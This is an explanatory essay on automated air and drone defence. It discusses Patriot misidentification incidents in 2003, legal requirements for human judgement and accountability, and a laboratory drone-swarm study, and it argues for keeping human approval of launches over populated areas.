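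Software can also repeat the same mistake at every site that runs it, whereas tired crews make different mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software classed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles, and the crews fired, killing three airmen. Both times, the crews had little time to decide and mostly the software's own information. Adding a person therefore helps only if that person has information the software lacks, such as a camera image or an air traffic controller's screen.

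According to Small Wars Journal, international humanitarian law requires human judgement about whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and faster computing doesn't provide that judgement. When software chooses the target, it is also harder to establish whether the commander, the manufacturer or the state is responsible. This adds to the difficulties of people hit by debris, who already have trouble proving whose missile it was. A defender could reduce the problem by recording what the sensors detected and why the software fired, which is much easier at a fixed site than on an expendable attack drone.

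According to the same article, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Interceptors that follow a target by themselves seem to conflict with this rule, so it probably means that a person must choose the target. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate" exactly. Swarmer's Fink has a similar view of attack drones and told AFP that the technology can't yet be trusted to decide what counts as a valid target.

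Public tests of automatic defence don't settle much of this. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo et al., 2026), three palm-sized drones guarded a small ground vehicle in a laboratory, circling it without GPS or radio contact with one another. When a fourth drone crossed an outer boundary, they moved to surround it, and when it crossed an inner one, they closed in. The experiment is good evidence that a small group of drones can coordinate a capture by itself.

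The indoor experiment does not show that the group would pick the right target. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, with some noise added, and the program treated any drone inside the inner boundary as an attacker. Over a city, that rule would also treat a news crew's drone, a police drone or a hobbyist's stray drone as an attacker. Nobody seems to have published a trial that measured how often an automatic system engages the wrong aircraft above a populated area. Such a trial would need to include birds, balloons, helicopters and friendly drones in realistic proportions.

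For now, there is a reasonable case for automatic launch over sea or farmland during a declared attack, if the airspace is closed and the interceptors are small. A commander can set the area, hours and weapons beforehand and stop the system at any moment. Over housing, a person should approve each launch unless the drone is seconds from a crowded building, because a mistaken shot there drops wreckage on people who were in no danger. In peacetime, nearly every drone near an airport or stadium is harmless, so automatic fire would mostly hit drones that pose no threat.
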